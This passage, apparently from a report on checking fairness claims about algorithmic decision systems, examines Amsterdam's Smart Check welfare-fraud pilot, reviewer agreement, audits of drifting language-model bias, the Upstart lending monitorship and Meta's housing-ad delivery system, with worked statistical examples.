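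The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both disparities had reversed since the first test. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been.

The city could not tell whether the model was fairer than its caseworkers would have been with the same applicants, because the model had entirely replaced their first selection. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but this doesn't provide a baseline if it means the check that the register describes. In that check, an employee saw an application because the model had flagged it. The employee could find that a flag was wrong, but the check couldn't show whether a caseworker working alone would have flagged the same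 person. Leaving a random share of the applications to caseworkers would have made the comparison possible.

The missing baseline may also explain why accounts of the pilot's performance conflict. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the model as no more effective than the caseworkers. No caseworkers screened the same applications, so both comparisons presumably rely on figures from an earlier period.

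One of the pilot's goals was to reduce the proportion of false positives, but that proportion can fall while the number of people wrongly flagged rises. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications and 40 of those flags are wrong, while the model flags 120 and 66 are wrong. The proportion of wrong flags falls from 57% to 55%, but 26 more people face a needless investigation.

### What could have caused the reversal

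Between the first test and the pilot, the city retrained the model, the applicants changed, and flags began to have consequences. The measured disparities reversed and the expected gain in performance didn't appear, but the published results don't show which change was responsible.

Reweighting is the most obvious explanation for the reversal by nationality, since it made the model less likely to flag non-Western people and may have overcorrected. But the same weights had produced near-equality in the tests, so something else would have to explain why they overcorrected in the pilot. Reweighting is a poor explanation for the reversal by sex, because the city used no weights for sex and the corrected model still wrongly flagged men more often in testing. One way to isolate the effect of reweighting would be to also score the pilot's applications with the original model and have investigators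 check those that only the original flags.

The applicants may have changed in ways that affected the model's accuracy for each group. The most visible change, from a sample with many positives to one with few, would probably have left non-Dutch people worse off, whereas in the pilot Dutch people were worse off. Suppose the corrected model wrongly flagged 15% of each group in a sample where 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch people were positives. Its false positive rates would then be 37.5% for non-Dutch people and 28.3% for Dutch people. If those rates stayed the same in live use and only 7% of each group were positives, the model would wrongly flag about 35% of non-Dutch people and 26% of Dutch people. A fall in the share of positives is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal unless the error rates changed too.

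That fall does help to explain why the model flagged so many people. A model trained mostly on positives gives scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. If positives look the same in both populations, and so do negatives, the correction is:

actual odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of a positive in use / odds of a positive in training)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Smart Check's threshold of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Positives made up 50% of the training data but only 7% of cases in use, so the actual odds at that threshold are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only people whose real probability of being positive was 56% or more, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

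Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low, and says raising it would have been an easy fix. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the city would have had to measure the disparities again at that threshold.

Inconsistent labels are another possibility. In the pilot, a flag counted as wrong when staff reviewed the application and disagreed with the model. These wrong flags fell more often on women and Dutch people, as the caseworkers' wrong flags had under the old process. This could happen if investigators were quicker to clear people in these groups, whoever had flagged them. That is speculation, and testing it would require a second, independent judgement on the same applications.

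Finally, the pilot was small enough for chance to matter. Lighthouse Reports' methodology includes no significance tests. For a rough calculation, suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, which is 22% more, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, chance would do so about 3% of the time. So "22% more likely" could be weak or fairly strong evidence of a real difference, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Comparing several groups also makes it more likely that at least one gap is due to chance.

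### How the journalists checked the system

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports sent Amsterdam a public records request for the model's code, data and documents. In other investigations it had fought for more than a year to get such material, but Amsterdam complied immediately, handing over documentation and several versions of the model. The reporters then made up an applicant to see what score the model would give.

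European data protection law prevented the city from sharing records of the people the model had scored. The journalists therefore wrote tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports believes this was the first arrangement of its kind.

The totals came as confusion matrices, tables that count correct flags, wrong flags, correct passes and missed cases. The city produced them for eight groupings of applicants: by sex, Dutch nationality, Western nationality, full-time parenthood, part-time parenthood, and whether they were under 30, under 40 or under 50. The tables covered the training and test data, the first test and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting.

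The journalists could use these counts to calculate any of the usual fairness measures, not just the one the city had chosen, which is how they found the growing disparity against parents. But tables that divide people by one characteristic at a time can't show how the model treated women with a migration background, the group de Zwart had worried about. Tables made at a single threshold also can't show what would have happened at another.

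Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that its method required trusting the city, which could have supplied wrong or even invented numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports.

It was more concerned that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. Officials couldn't recreate the original split between training and test cases, which could affect the results because a model usually performs better on cases it was trained on. The new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. The uncertainty matters most for the reweighted model because the city went ahead with the pilot based on that model's test results.

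### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to abandon Smart Check. He argued that the system would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown enough need for it to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot.

The city was more cautious than the journalists, who concluded that the model was biased. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the bias analysis was inconclusive, and the alderman stopped the project because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm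 Deloitte. It had expected the system to save €2.4 million a year.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, also said that the city couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate, but that he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. A year would have been a sensible length of time to measure the disparity by sex. If the true rates of wrongful flags were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, an evaluator would need about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take a year to collect at 1,600 every three months. During that year, however, the city would have been using a model it suspected of bias to help choose which applicants to investigate.

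The advisory council had opposed the project since March 2022, when it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Its criticism led the city to drop age from the model, but the council wanted the whole project stopped. Council member Anke van der Vliet told the reporters that the existing process was discriminatory too.

Stopping Smart Check meant returning to the manual process, which the city's test had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. The model had erred in the same direction in the pilot, and without a baseline nobody can say which was worse. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the choice "a bit like no decision". Meuwese and colleagues argue that anyone examining an algorithm for bias should also examine the manual alternative. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed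 publication several times.

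## Validation where goals are unclear and practice varies

Amsterdam's staff could interpret "investigation worthy" differently, so nobody could be sure that a flag counted as an error really was one. Many organisations have the same problem when staff are supposed to help "those in greatest need" but disagree about who that is, and no later outcome shows who was right. An evaluator can still check claims about such a system, but each claim must be narrow and limited to a stated part of the decision process.

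### From policy goal to result

Suppose a city gives grants to tenants who are behind on their rent.

| Step | In this city | How a disparity can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Keep tenants from losing their homes | The council never decided whether families take priority over single people |
| Prediction target | The landlord files for eviction within a year | Tenants without a written lease often have to leave without a court case |
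| Score | Estimated probability of a filing | The model predicts less well for one group |
| Recommendation | Offer a grant if the score is above a threshold | The threshold suits one group's scores better than another's |
| Staff decision | A caseworker offers a grant or doesn't | Caseworkers overrule the model more often for one group |
| Result for the tenant | The tenant stays or has to leave | Some landlords refuse the money and evict anyway |

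A fairness constraint normally applies to the score or the recommendation, but "The city treats tenants fairly" is a claim about everything in the table, so testing the model alone can't confirm it.

### How staff can undo a constraint

Suppose 1,000 tenants from each of two groups, A and B, apply for grants, and 200 in each group would lose their homes without help. The constrained model recommends grants for 300 people in each group, including 160 of those 200, so demographic parity and equalised odds both hold exactly. Caseworkers then follow 90% of the recommendations for group A and 70% of those for group B.

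| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for a grant | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| In danger and recommended | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Receive a grant | 270 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |
| In danger and receive a grant | 144 of 200 (72%) | 112 of 200 (56%) |

The impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.78, and a gap of 16 points opens between the true positive rates. Caseworkers can also give grants to people the model passed over, so the final rate in each group is:

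final rate = r × f + (1 − r) × a

Here r is the share of people the model recommends, f is the share of its recommendations that staff follow, and a is the share of the people it doesn't recommend whom staff add. For tenants in danger, r is 0.8. To bring group B back up to 72%, caseworkers would have to find and help 80% of the people in danger whom the model missed.

The last row of the table assumes that caseworkers turn down people in danger as often as anyone else. If they turned down only people who didn't need the money, everyone in danger whom the model recommended would still get a grant, and the true positive rates would stay at 80%. The impact ratio would be 0.78 either way, so uneven overrides are a reason to examine the overruled cases but don't prove that staff treated anyone unfairly.

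Overrides can also narrow a gap, as they did in Allegheny County. In the Colorado trial, showing staff the score narrowed one among low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills found that social workers who could see the score investigated low-scoring black children less often than those who couldn't, and about as often as other low-scoring children. The trial included few black children, so the result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

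In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges who received risk scores at sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response but systematically deviated from the recommendations, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these deviations, and black defendants received longer sentences.

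The most direct test of fair advice is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's research centre. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of real people, and earned money according to how well one of the chosen people had done at a simple task. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to decide alone, with a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, or with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

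Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead of women. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and their stated preferences influenced their choices equally in all three conditions. Testing only the fair AI's grades would not have revealed the remaining nationality bias.

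This "fair" AI had no fairness constraint, because the researchers had trouble satisfying one for both attributes at once and removed the attributes instead. The stakes were also only a few euros. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination, but the experiment better supports the conclusion that oversight fails to remove it, since no group of applicants received the AI's decisions without human oversight.

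In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened CVs with recommendations from simulated AI models that researchers had built with known racial preferences. Because the researchers set the bias, they could measure how much of it reached the final choices. An organisation can run a similar test on its own staff before launch. For fraud detection, *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) likewise argues that pilots and audits should cover how examiners use a score, since examiners may trust it too much or look mainly for familiar kinds of fraud.

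### Three kinds of validity

A measure is valid to the extent that it captures what its users intend. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to audits as well as models. Social scientists commonly distinguish content, criterion and construct validity, although *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) notes that some disciplines treat the first two as parts of construct validity.

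Content validity means that a measure covers all the important parts of a concept and nothing irrelevant. If the city's audit reports only the share of men and women who get grants, it leaves out race, the size of the grants and how long people waited. Fairness is especially hard to cover because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values. One councillor may want equal help for equal need, while another wants each neighbourhood to get an equal share, so the auditor has to say which idea of fairness the audit measures.

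Criterion validity means that a measure agrees with a trusted outside standard, which may be a later event. Coston and colleagues cite the Allegheny tool, whose score predicts removal from home but also identified children at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. An evaluator would have to check this agreement separately in each group to support a claim about fairness. The outside standard must also not share the measure's flaws. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other scores based on arrests, but that correlation would be weak evidence about crime.

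The choice of standard also affects how much a constraint appears to worsen outcomes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that a constraint does not reduce public safety if its correction is no larger than the racial bias in arrest data.

Construct validity, the broadest kind, concerns whether a measure reflects the concept itself instead of something related to it. Suppose the city cites as evidence of fairness that 2% of tenants in each group complain about their treatment. Treatment could still be unequal, because complaint rates also depend on who knows how to complain and who expects it to help. One check is to look at a month when a known error harmed only group B. If B's complaints didn't rise, complaints are a poor measure of fair treatment.

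A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure in the UK's Universal Credit benefit, which added up a claimant's wages over a month that began on the date they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Recalculating the same claimants' income with a different start date would have exposed the problem, even without agreement on what a fair benefit is.

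### What can be checked when staff disagree

Two caseworkers may disagree about a fact, such as whether a tenant will be evicted, and if the tenant gets no help, the answer eventually becomes known. They may also disagree about priorities. If one puts families first and the other helps whoever applied first, no data can settle which of them is right, so there is no single error rate to calculate.

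An evaluator can still check whether staff followed the existing rules and whether they decide differently on files that differ only in the applicant's name. The evaluator can also calculate error rates for cases on which all reviewers agree, but this leaves out borderline cases, where most of the unequal treatment may happen.

A conclusion may also hold under every standard that staff use. Suppose a strict reviewer thinks that 100 tenants in each group should have received grants, and the city gave grants to 80 of them in group A and 65 in group B. A generous reviewer puts the number at 200 in each group, of whom the city gave grants to 140 in A and 112 in B. The gap is 15 percentage points by the first standard and 14 by the second, so group B did worse under both. If group B did worse by one standard and better by the other, the evaluator should report both results and leave the choice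 of standard to whoever sets the policy.

### A procedure for checking a fairness claim

The evaluator starts by writing down the claim and what would refute it. In their protocol, Coston and colleagues suggest asking what one would want to know from an oracle that could see the future, then comparing the answer with the available data. In child protection, one might want to know whether a child will suffer harm within a year. The agency's records show whether someone reports the family again, but people report poor families and families of colour more often at the same level of risk. Researchers have not yet tested the protocol with the staff who would use it, but the oracle question is useful because people must state the goal before they look at what is easy to measure.

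For the city, the claim might be: "Among tenants whom reviewers judge to be in danger of losing their homes, the share who receive grants differs by no more than 5 percentage points between groups A and B." The evidence supports the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5 points, refutes it if the whole interval lies outside that range, and is inconclusive otherwise.

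If about 70% of such tenants get grants in both groups, the evaluator needs nearly 1,800 of them per group for an 80% chance of supporting the claim. With a tolerance of 10 points, about 440 per group would be enough. A city that can't review that many cases should report its result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

Next, independent reviewers judge a sample of cases. They should see each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the score, the caseworker's decision or, where possible, the applicant's group. A reviewer who knows that the model flagged someone may look harder for a reason to agree. The sample has to include people the model did not flag and cases where staff overruled the model's recommendation. If overruled cases are rare, the evaluator can sample more of them and weight the results to match their actual share of all cases.

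### Measuring agreement between reviewers

At least two reviewers should judge each case separately, before they discuss it. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of the same 100 cases.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer doesn't flag | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80% of cases, which sounds good. But they would often agree by chance, because both leave most cases unflagged. If each flagged a random 20%, both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and neither would flag 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

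κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.375, the reviewers share some idea of what deserves a flag, but when one flags a case, the other agrees only half the time. With 100 cases, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.62.

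Kappa depends on how often reviewers flag cases. If two reviewers each flag half the cases and agree on 80% of all cases, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. An evaluator who compares kappa between two groups should therefore also report the raw agreement and the flag rates.

Low agreement limits what anyone can conclude about the model. No system can match both reviewers on more than 80% of these cases, so a model that disagrees with one reviewer 20% of the time may be doing as well as a second human. Unequal agreement can also create a false disparity between groups. If a perfect model is scored against a reviewer who is wrong about 5% of cases in A and 15% in B, it will appear to have an error rate three times as high in B.

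Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may share a prejudice. The evaluator should compare the reviewers' judgements with other imperfect evidence, such as appeals, later evictions and interviews with tenants. If sources with different weaknesses support the same conclusion, that conclusion is much stronger.

How a question is posed can change an audit's result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five language models about applications that differed only in the applicant's name. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found the same advantage in ratings for hiring, lending and medical triage, at about half the size. Any ranking penalty in hiring was smaller than the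 benchmark's, and the lending and triage results were too imprecise to show whether the same was true there. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect measured, so an audit that always listed one group first could have mistaken the effect of order for bias.

### How practitioners assess fairness

Few organisations have worked this way. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of fairness work in commercial product teams, based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners. Teams mostly reacted to complaints, and one engineer said that you find out about a fairness problem "if someone raises hell online". About half of the survey respondents said it was very accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. The researchers asked roughly a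 quarter of respondents whether their team had fairness metrics, and only 23% of those said yes.

Practice at lenders is very different, according to *The Fair Lending Model*, a recent study based on interviews with 35 people, including engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team, and nearly all said they had to test their models for discrimination. The contrast with 2019 probably has more to do with regulation than with time. A lawyer at one lender said the lender "wouldn't even do this review" without the legal risk, and interviewees named examinations by regulators as a stronger motive than lawsuits.

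The tests varied widely. Some lenders compared approval rates between groups. Another lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considered the model low-risk if it didn't make the difference worse. This test uses past outcomes as the baseline, and the records cover only people who got loans. Most lenders looked for a fairer model by removing one feature at a time, but a few built thousands of alternatives and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. Tests usually covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too.

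Business managers decided whether to use a fairer model when one was found, and they rarely had a fixed rule for how much performance to give up. One interviewee had met modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another complained that lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Many lenders also kept race data away from the people who built the models, so a modeller might learn that a model had failed without learning why.

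Interviews are good evidence of how practices differ but weak evidence of how common each practice is. The lending researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own networks. After they finished, the federal regulator dropped disparate impact from its lending rules in 2026, so lenders may test less now. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), another interview study, warns that volunteers may care more about fairness than their colleagues do and may overstate how much they do about it. Asking to see the latest test report would help check such answers.

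### When an audit expires

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. That matters most for organisations that rent a language model from a provider, because the provider can change it without asking them. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured such changes with 248,400 calls to models from five providers over 13 months. The task was to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in university and name, with the names suggesting gender and origin.

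Only one of the four models tested in September 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts. The premium for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium of 0.30 for French names had disappeared. Both premiums changed at least four times as much over the year as they did over the following five weeks.

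A joint test of nine effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the stricter test, which treats the 36 names, not the thousands of calls, as the sample. This test allows for the possibility that another set of French names might have given a different result. The evidence that something changed is therefore fairly good, although it comes from one model, but the evidence for what changed is weak. Facchini also developed the hypothesis after collecting both sets of data, and couldn't tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only altered how it ran.

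The direction of the university effect was more stable. All 16 runs of the baseline pitch, including those on newer models, favoured founders from elite universities, but the form of the bias could change. DeepSeek's 2025 model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund elite founders than others, while its 2026 successor was 33 points more likely. Among funded founders, the gap in funding amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who repeated the old audit and looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

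Racial bias can reverse in newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 language models on more than 24,000 paired job applications each. The older bias favoured white applicants, while every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of 0.4 to 3 points in favour of black applicants. An employer that kept its correction for the old bias after upgrading to a newer model could widen the gap in favour of black applicants.

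New York City accepts an audit of hiring software for up to a year, but Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the provider gave less than it had promised. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one model to its successor, and announced this on its website but not in the model's responses.

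Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, and recording which version produced each response. The record should also include the date, prompt, settings, threshold and instructions to staff, because a change in any of these can alter the decisions. Since a provider may not announce every change, an organisation could also run a fixed set of test applications every month and investigate if the results change more than usual.

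### Can an audit approve an unjust purpose?

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit usually begins after an institution has chosen the system's goal. A system with equal error rates can still serve a punitive welfare policy, and a successful audit may make that policy look neutral and scientific, which they call "bias laundering". They want auditors to examine who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can challenge a decision.

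This is a good objection to the claim that a system is fair because it passed an audit, but a weaker one to checking whether the city gives grants to equally endangered tenants at equal rates. The city either does or doesn't, whatever one thinks of the policy, and tenants have an interest in knowing which. Even someone who opposes using a model to choose whom to investigate for welfare fraud has reason to care whether the model wrongly flags more women than men. Ragnedda and Ruiu call existing audits necessary and propose adding their own questions to them.

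People may remember the word "passed" and forget the claim. An auditor can reduce this risk by putting the narrow claim in the headline and not using the word "fair" on its own. The order of the questions also matters. Coston and colleagues criticise checklists that ask whether a team has completed every step before release, because that question presupposes release. They would first ask whether a model is appropriate for the decision at all. Answering that requires evidence such as council minutes, contracts and appeal records, which equal error rates can't replace.

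## Outside reviews of lending and advertising systems

A fairness claim is more convincing when people outside the organisation have checked it, but they can check only what they can see. Pymetrics let its auditors read its source code, while Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals. Two American cases, one in lending and one in advertising, show how much such access matters.

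The online lender Upstart let the law firm Relman Colfax retrain its model and look for fairer versions. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports. Meta, which owns Facebook, had to change how it delivers housing ads after a federal lawsuit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) is one of a series of official reports on whether Meta met the agreed targets. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the same system by buying ads, without Meta's help.

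| | Upstart's monitor | Meta's official reviewer | Independent test of Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Relman Colfax and two partner firms | Guidehouse | Imana and colleagues |
| Who pays | Not disclosed in the final report | Meta | Partly the US National Science Foundation |
| What the reviewer sees | Loan records and modelling methods | Meta's totals for each housing ad | What any advertiser sees |
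| What the review measures | Approval disparities and prediction errors | How closely an ad's audience matches the people eligible to see it | The same match, the number of people reached, and the cost |
| What could go undetected | Rejected applicants who would have repaid | Wrong totals, higher costs, fewer people reached | Effects on other advertisers' ads |

### The agreement to monitor Upstart

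Upstart uses machine learning to assess and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model considers unusual factors, such as where an applicant went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

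Before the monitor tested anything, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by graduates' average income instead of students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where one racial minority made up at least 80% of students had the same average as other colleges. The monitor therefore never tested the version that had prompted the complaint, and took no position on whether the complaint was right.

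The review found no evidence that any single variable in the later model acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not detect whether the model combined several variables into a proxy.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, found a disparity in approvals. It looked for a fairer model whenever a group's impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, and the difference was statistically significant. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022, although the 2022 figures came from Upstart and the monitor did not repeat its full analysis on them. Relman Colfax notes that credit models often produce such a disparity for at least one group, and that the disparity alone doesn't prove a legal violation.

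### The search for a less discriminatory model

As the monitor understood US law at the time, a lending practice with a disparate impact could be illegal if another practice would reasonably serve the lender's needs as well, with less disparate impact. Lawyers call the other practice a less discriminatory alternative.

The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), describes how the monitor searched for a less discriminatory version of the model. The monitor retrained the model with many combinations of variables and training settings, then measured each version's accuracy and disparities. It would recommend a version only if its accuracy was not meaningfully worse and it created no significant new disparity for another group.

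Two candidate models stood out. The monitor measured their accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both defaults and early repayment. A lower score means better accuracy.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Effect on disparities | Smaller for black and Hispanic applicants | Smaller still, with every group's impact ratio at 0.90 or more |
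| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative model would have increased its direct income, while the banks and investors would have borne the expected loss. But the profit estimates assume the existing model's predictions are correct. If the existing model wrongly rates someone as a bad risk and an alternative approves them, the calculation includes a loss that would never happen. The monitor thought this likely, because all three models appeared to predict too many defaults.

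Upstart's records couldn't settle the question, because they showed repayment only for people who had received loans. The public version of the report also leaves out the existing model's error score as commercially sensitive, so outside readers can't tell whether 4.8 points is a large or trivial loss of accuracy.

The monitor favoured Model 2. When the monitor looked only at defaults and not early repayment, Model 2 predicted them about as well as the existing model. Model 4 missed slightly more defaulters but labelled fewer good borrowers as likely to default.

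Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, which left Model 2 as an alternative to a model Upstart no longer used. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart repeat the search on its current model and at each later update. As a result, nobody tried Model 2 on new applicants, and its benefits have been estimated only from old records.

### When is an alternative as good as the existing model?

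Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose.

Suppose a lender divides its loan records into five parts. It trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part once. It does the same with an alternative model that raises the impact ratio for black applicants from 0.84 to 0.88. If the lender approves half of its white applicants, the alternative would approve 20 more of every 1,000 black applicants.

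| Error score | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative | 474 | 496 | 505 | 513 | 537 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Under a rule of exact equality, the lender rejects the alternative because 505 is worse than 500.

The monitor's rule allows for uncertainty in the existing model's score. That score has a standard deviation of 22.4 across the five parts, so the standard error of its average is 22.4/√5, or 10 points. The monitor would accept any alternative whose average is no more than one standard error worse. The limit here is 510, so this alternative passes. The standard error for Upstart's model was also 10 points, which is why Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. With a limit of two standard errors, Model 4 would also have passed.

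Upstart objected that this compares the wrong things. Upstart tests both models on the same data and measures the uncertainty in the difference between them. In the example, records that are hard for one model are also hard for the other, so most of the variation cancels out. The average difference is 5 points with a standard error of 0.7, and the alternative is worse on all five parts. By this test the alternative is clearly less accurate, so the lender rejects it. Upstart added that its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible, because investors who lose money can invest elsewhere.

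The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Developers optimize the existing model for the chosen score, so a fairer alternative will usually score at least slightly worse. A lender that insists on an equal score would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and its elaborate tests could become "window-dressing".

To support this, the monitor trained two models on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the other model. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of five parts. This suggests that small differences in testing may not last, but the evidence is thin. The test covered only one later quarter and used a simplified version of Upstart's model. The monitor had also used data up to early 2021 to decide which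 variables to remove, so the fairer model may have benefited from information about the period it was supposed to predict.

Upstart has the better argument about how to detect a difference, and the monitor has the better argument about whether detecting one is enough. But the monitor's margin is a poor measure of how much accuracy a lender can reasonably give up. With 100 independent sets of test records as variable as the five above, the standard error would shrink to 2.2 points and the same alternative would fail, even though adopting it would be no worse for the lender than before. The margin would also be wider for a lender whose model performed less consistently.

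It would make more sense to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then check whether the difference between the models is smaller. As Relman Colfax suggests, a lender's other decisions, such as how far it lets accuracy fall before rebuilding a model, can help set the limit. Upstart typically updates its model only if the error score improves by at least 1 point, which suggests it doesn't consider smaller differences worth acting on. Model 2's loss was almost five times that threshold.

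No court has had to choose between the two rules, and the monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the question unresolved. By then Upstart had improved its tests before each model update and adopted the 0.90 threshold. It had also developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing. Citing the cost, it generally planned to use this method to reduce a disparity only when an impact ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The final report includes no figures on whether more black applicants received loans because of the review.

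### How Meta's system changes who sees an ad

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, claiming that the algorithms Meta used to deliver housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid the maximum penalty, $115,054, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

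An ad can reach a skewed audience even if the advertiser targets everyone. Meta (2023) explains that people's interests and activity can affect how its services distribute ads to different groups. Each time Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The winner depends on this total:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

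The estimated action rate is Meta's estimate of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If Meta's model predicts that women are more likely to click, the ad will tend to win more auctions for women.

The Variance Reduction System regularly measures which groups have seen the ad so far, then raises or lowers the bids for particular users to bring the audience closer to its target. The part that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the audience, but not the user's race or sex.

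Unlike a classifier, the system doesn't use a threshold to sort people into classes, and the same person may see an ad after one auction and not after the next. Its goal still resembles demographic parity because it concerns each group's share of the audience, not who would benefit from the ad, so it needs no outcome data.

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The settlement measures the disparity for each ad like this:

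variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

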